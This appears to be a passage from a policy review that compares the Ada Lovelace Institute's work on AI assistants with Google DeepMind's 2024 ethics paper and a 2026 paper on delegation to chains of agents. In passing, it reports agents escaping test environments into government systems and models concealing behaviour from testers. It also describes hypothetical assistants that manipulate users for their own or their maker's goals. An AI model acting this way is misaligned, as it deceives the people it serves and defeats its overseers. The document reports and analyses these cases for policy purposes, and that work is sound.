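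A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since added to the pressure for reform. *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including inadequate liability and redress. The MPs suggest combining several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and digital rights with remedies. They focus on the most capable models, following incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems.

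An AI Bill focused on the most powerful models might do little for users of assistants. Rijo recalls that in the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A witness later said, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had described the planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would not cover a small company selling a wellbeing app built on an older model.

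## Comparison with Google DeepMind's 2024 paper

Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024, four months before the Ada Lovelace Institute began its project and 19 months before Farmer's report. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling led the team of 57 authors who wrote the book-length paper. Gabriel and colleagues wanted to give the first systematic treatment of the ethical and social questions that assistants raise. They wrote before most of the products existed because they thought that by the time the effects were certain, it would probably be too late to change them.

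*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* begins with the technology and its possible uses. It then covers what values an assistant should follow, how it could affect its user's wellbeing, and how criminals could misuse it. The next chapters examine the relationship between user and assistant, including manipulation, trust and privacy. The last chapters deal with effects on society, such as misinformation, changes to the economy, and inequality between people who have assistants and people who don't.

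The institute's project page and Smakman's 2024 post and 2025 article don't name the DeepMind paper, and none of them openly adopts or disputes its ideas. Some of the wording is similar. In 2024 Smakman warned of "an emotional or material dependence" on assistants, a few months after Gabriel and colleagues had warned of "emotional entanglement or material dependence". This is weak evidence of borrowing, because people who write about the same subject often choose the same words, and it doesn't settle whether Farmer's report cites the paper. The other parallels between the two bodies of work are not signs of influence.

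### Two definitions of an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant table. The assistant asks what food she likes, looks at her calendar, searches the web, checks the options with her and submits the booking form. It checks with her before booking because acting in line with her expectations mostly means not surprising her.

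*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* constructs a definition of "AI assistant" that is meant to be useful for ethical debate, rather than trying to discover what people already mean by the term, because usage was changing too quickly. The definition depends on what designers intend a system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a faulty one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's definition, based on conversation, personalisation and role, is partly about intentions and partly about abilities. It might exclude a product designed as a personal shopper that can't follow a conversation beyond two messages.

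The two definitions differ most over companion apps. The institute's definition clearly covers a companion that only talks. A strict reading of DeepMind's would exclude it, because it doesn't plan and carry out actions for the user. Gabriel and colleagues apply their definition more loosely, though. They list Inflection's Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, among the earliest advanced assistants, and they discuss companions and relationship counsellors at length.

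A personal shopping agent that meets the institute's definition also meets DeepMind's. Gabriel and colleagues would also include an agent on a shop's website that finds and buys a kettle but keeps no information about the customer. They would call it an "impersonal" assistant, one that helps whoever needs it. It probably isn't an Advanced AI Assistant in the institute's sense, because it has little personalisation and not much of a human-like role. In practice, the two groups are mostly worried about the same products.

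### Four parties and eight failures

Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on an appropriate set of values. This is partly a technical problem, but someone also has to decide which values are appropriate. In the chapter on alignment, Gabriel and Keeling start with the user. They consider an assistant aligned with her if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats alignment as a relation between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, because a user may want help with harming someone else. It says assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. It considers an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense or harms someone without benefiting anybody.

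| Who benefits | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates her to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | Its manipulation spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | She uses it to dominate other people |
| Developer | User | It manipulates her to serve its maker's goals |
| Developer | Society | Its maker profits while undermining valuable institutions |
| Society | User | It restricts her too much for the sake of national security |
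| Nobody | User | It breaks and harms her |
| Nobody | Society | It treats people unfairly, to no one's advantage |

An assistant could have its "own goals" without anything like human ambition. For example, a system trained to satisfy its user might learn to steer her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

The table leaves out an assistant that favours its user over its developer. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of strong privacy protections that deprive a company of valuable data. They accept that such a product might fail commercially, but they don't count this as an ethical failure.

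Farmer's distinction between assistants that go wrong and assistants that cause harm while working as designed fits this scheme fairly well. A legal assistant that invents a deadline harms its user and benefits nobody. The savings assistant that earns its maker a commission favours the developer over the user.

The savings case also shows why the scheme needs more than a test of whether the user benefits. The woman got a better rate than she had before, but she expected the best account available and didn't get it. If everyone came to expect assistants to favour their partners, the same advice would no longer surprise her, but she would still lose £50 a year.

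Many developers hold that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, but this standard might not reveal the problem either. Everything the assistant told her was true, and it did help. Gabriel and colleagues consider the standard a useful start, but they think it deals poorly with conflicts between different people's interests.

The hardest part of their account is deciding when an advantage is disproportionate. A company has to earn money, and few people would object to a subscription with a clear price. Gabriel and colleagues would settle such questions with principles chosen through a fair public process, such as consulting representative samples of society. They criticise the current practice, in which developers often choose the principles privately. A fair process would be unlikely to approve a hidden commission but might approve one that the assistant disclosed, and a regulator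 would still have to decide how large it could be.

### Does the account cover corporate power?

Much of the institute's concern about companies also appears in the DeepMind paper. Gabriel and colleagues write that commercial aims can lead developers to keep users dependent or extract information from them. They also expect companies to have a financial reason to lock users in to one assistant. Smakman makes similar points about hidden commercial interests and reliance.

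Farmer's question about the balance of power is harder to fit among the eight failures. If one company supplied nine out of ten assistants in the country, and its product always recommended the best savings account, users would do well, good banks would gain customers, and none of the eight failures would have occurred. But every bank would depend on that company's recommendations, and the company could start charging banks for them the next year. Someone who worries about gatekeepers would object to the company's position before it did anything wrong.

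Gabriel and colleagues do include society as one of their four parties, and they ask what gives developers the right to decide how assistants behave. Their paper also has chapters on access to assistants and their economic effects. But their account of alignment is mainly a way to judge an assistant's behaviour. Some of the ways that companies gain power don't involve that behaviour, so testing every assistant for alignment wouldn't reveal them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that platform companies can buy promising rivals or otherwise hold them back. They add that a newcomer might defeat the established companies and then run the same kind of platform.

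DeepMind's paper therefore covers only part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern, which extends into competition policy. Sally Hubbard addresses both parts in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* She argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The second option looks much weaker after the e-book experiment by Salvi and his co-authors, in which disclosure made little difference.

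### What each asks for

Gabriel and colleagues address developers, researchers, policymakers and the public. They ask developers not to rely only on what users seem to prefer, since people often click on things that do them no good. They also ask developers who want to improve users' wellbeing to explain what they mean by it. To limit misuse, they recommend monitoring systems after release, disclosing problems responsibly, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Governments are best placed to write laws, but developers' early design choices matter too.

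Existing tests tend to examine the model by itself. Gabriel and colleagues' main request to researchers is for evaluations that also cover how people use assistants, how assistants interact with each other, and how they affect society.

A test of the model behind the wellbeing app in the institute's scenarios might send it a hundred messages from people in crisis and count how often it suggests a doctor. The app could score well and still fail a woman who never sends an alarming message but sees less and less of her friends over six months. Researchers would have to follow real users to detect this failure. The trials of practical dependence by Liu, Christian and colleagues are short studies of this kind.

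The institute also supports testing. In 2024 Smakman called for rigorous tests of whether assistants work as intended in areas such as law and mental health care, and for research into their effects on those sectors. She went further, suggesting that assistants may be unsuitable for such sensitive work, and raised the possibility of new legal protections and mandatory design requirements.

The institute's legal study then covered what happens after someone has been harmed, which no evaluation of an assistant can show. But an evaluation could provide evidence for a legal claim. The user of the wellbeing app had little evidence for a negligence claim, and a published study of long-term users might have shown that the maker knew about the danger. Companies have little reason to publish unflattering studies voluntarily, so publication would probably require a legal duty like the one the Joint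 Committee on Human Rights later proposed.

### A paper by a developer

Google makes assistants, and Gabriel and colleagues name its Gemini models among the early examples. Of the 57 authors, 52 list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Google Research or Google's Jigsaw. The other five are Matija Franklin of University College London, Josh Goldstein of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology, Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh and Joel Lehman, an independent researcher. Vallor, a professor of AI and data ethics, discussed the paper with Gabriel in Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*.

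Outside co-authors can challenge a company's assumptions, but five out of 57 is a small share, and two Google employees wrote the alignment chapter. Still, that chapter treats a developer's exploitation of users as a basic form of misalignment and doesn't count lost profits as an ethical failure. People who build assistants also know things about them that outsiders don't.

Readers can judge the arguments for themselves, so the authorship is mostly a reason to look for what the paper leaves out. One possible example is the category of "developer", which includes corporations, states, collectives and independent researchers. It puts a company with billions of users in the same group as someone who writes an assistant in her spare time. That makes sense for a general theory of alignment, but it makes differences in market power easy to overlook.

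Gabriel and colleagues also expect their paper to have blind spots because experts wrote most of it. They recommend research that involves the people affected, which the Ada Lovelace Institute later planned to do.

### From assistants to chains of agents

In February 2026, Google DeepMind researchers returned to the subject with *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents. It cites the 2024 paper, which Nenad Tomašev and Matija Franklin had both worked on. Franklin had since moved to Google DeepMind. In the framework, delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, and it needs clear limits and some basis for trust. An AI agent can delegate tasks to other agents or humans, as well as receive tasks from them.

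Suppose a man asks his assistant to book a holiday. The assistant hands the hotel booking to a second agent, which uses a third to pay, and the third pays for the wrong month. The man may not know that the other two agents exist. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such chains spread responsibility so widely that nobody can tell who is to blame.

They suggest that each agent should monitor the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. An independent party would certify that each agent's checks are reliable. Each agent would pass on only the permissions needed for the next step, so the third could pay for one hotel but not open the man's bank account. Actions that are hard to reverse would need stricter control, which could include a person's approval when the stakes are high. This would give the man much better evidence of what went wrong, although who owes him a refund would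 still be a legal question.

Tomašev and colleagues say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda that conflicts with their users' instructions, though they cite experiments in which models concealed their behaviour from testers. They expect conflicts to become more complicated as agents act for many people and organisations. The savings assistant is already a simple case of such a conflict, because the agenda is its maker's.

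Their framework could help there too. If a result is too hard to verify, they would break the task into smaller parts until someone can check each one. The saver can't easily tell whether her rate is the best available, but she could ask for a list of every account and its rate. She could then have a second agent with no connection to the bank or the first assistant's maker check the list for omissions.

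It is much harder to see how this would work for a companion or wellbeing app. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some tasks depend on personal preference and need repeated human feedback. A lonely user can say whether she enjoyed a conversation, but her answer may be least reliable when she has become dependent on the app.
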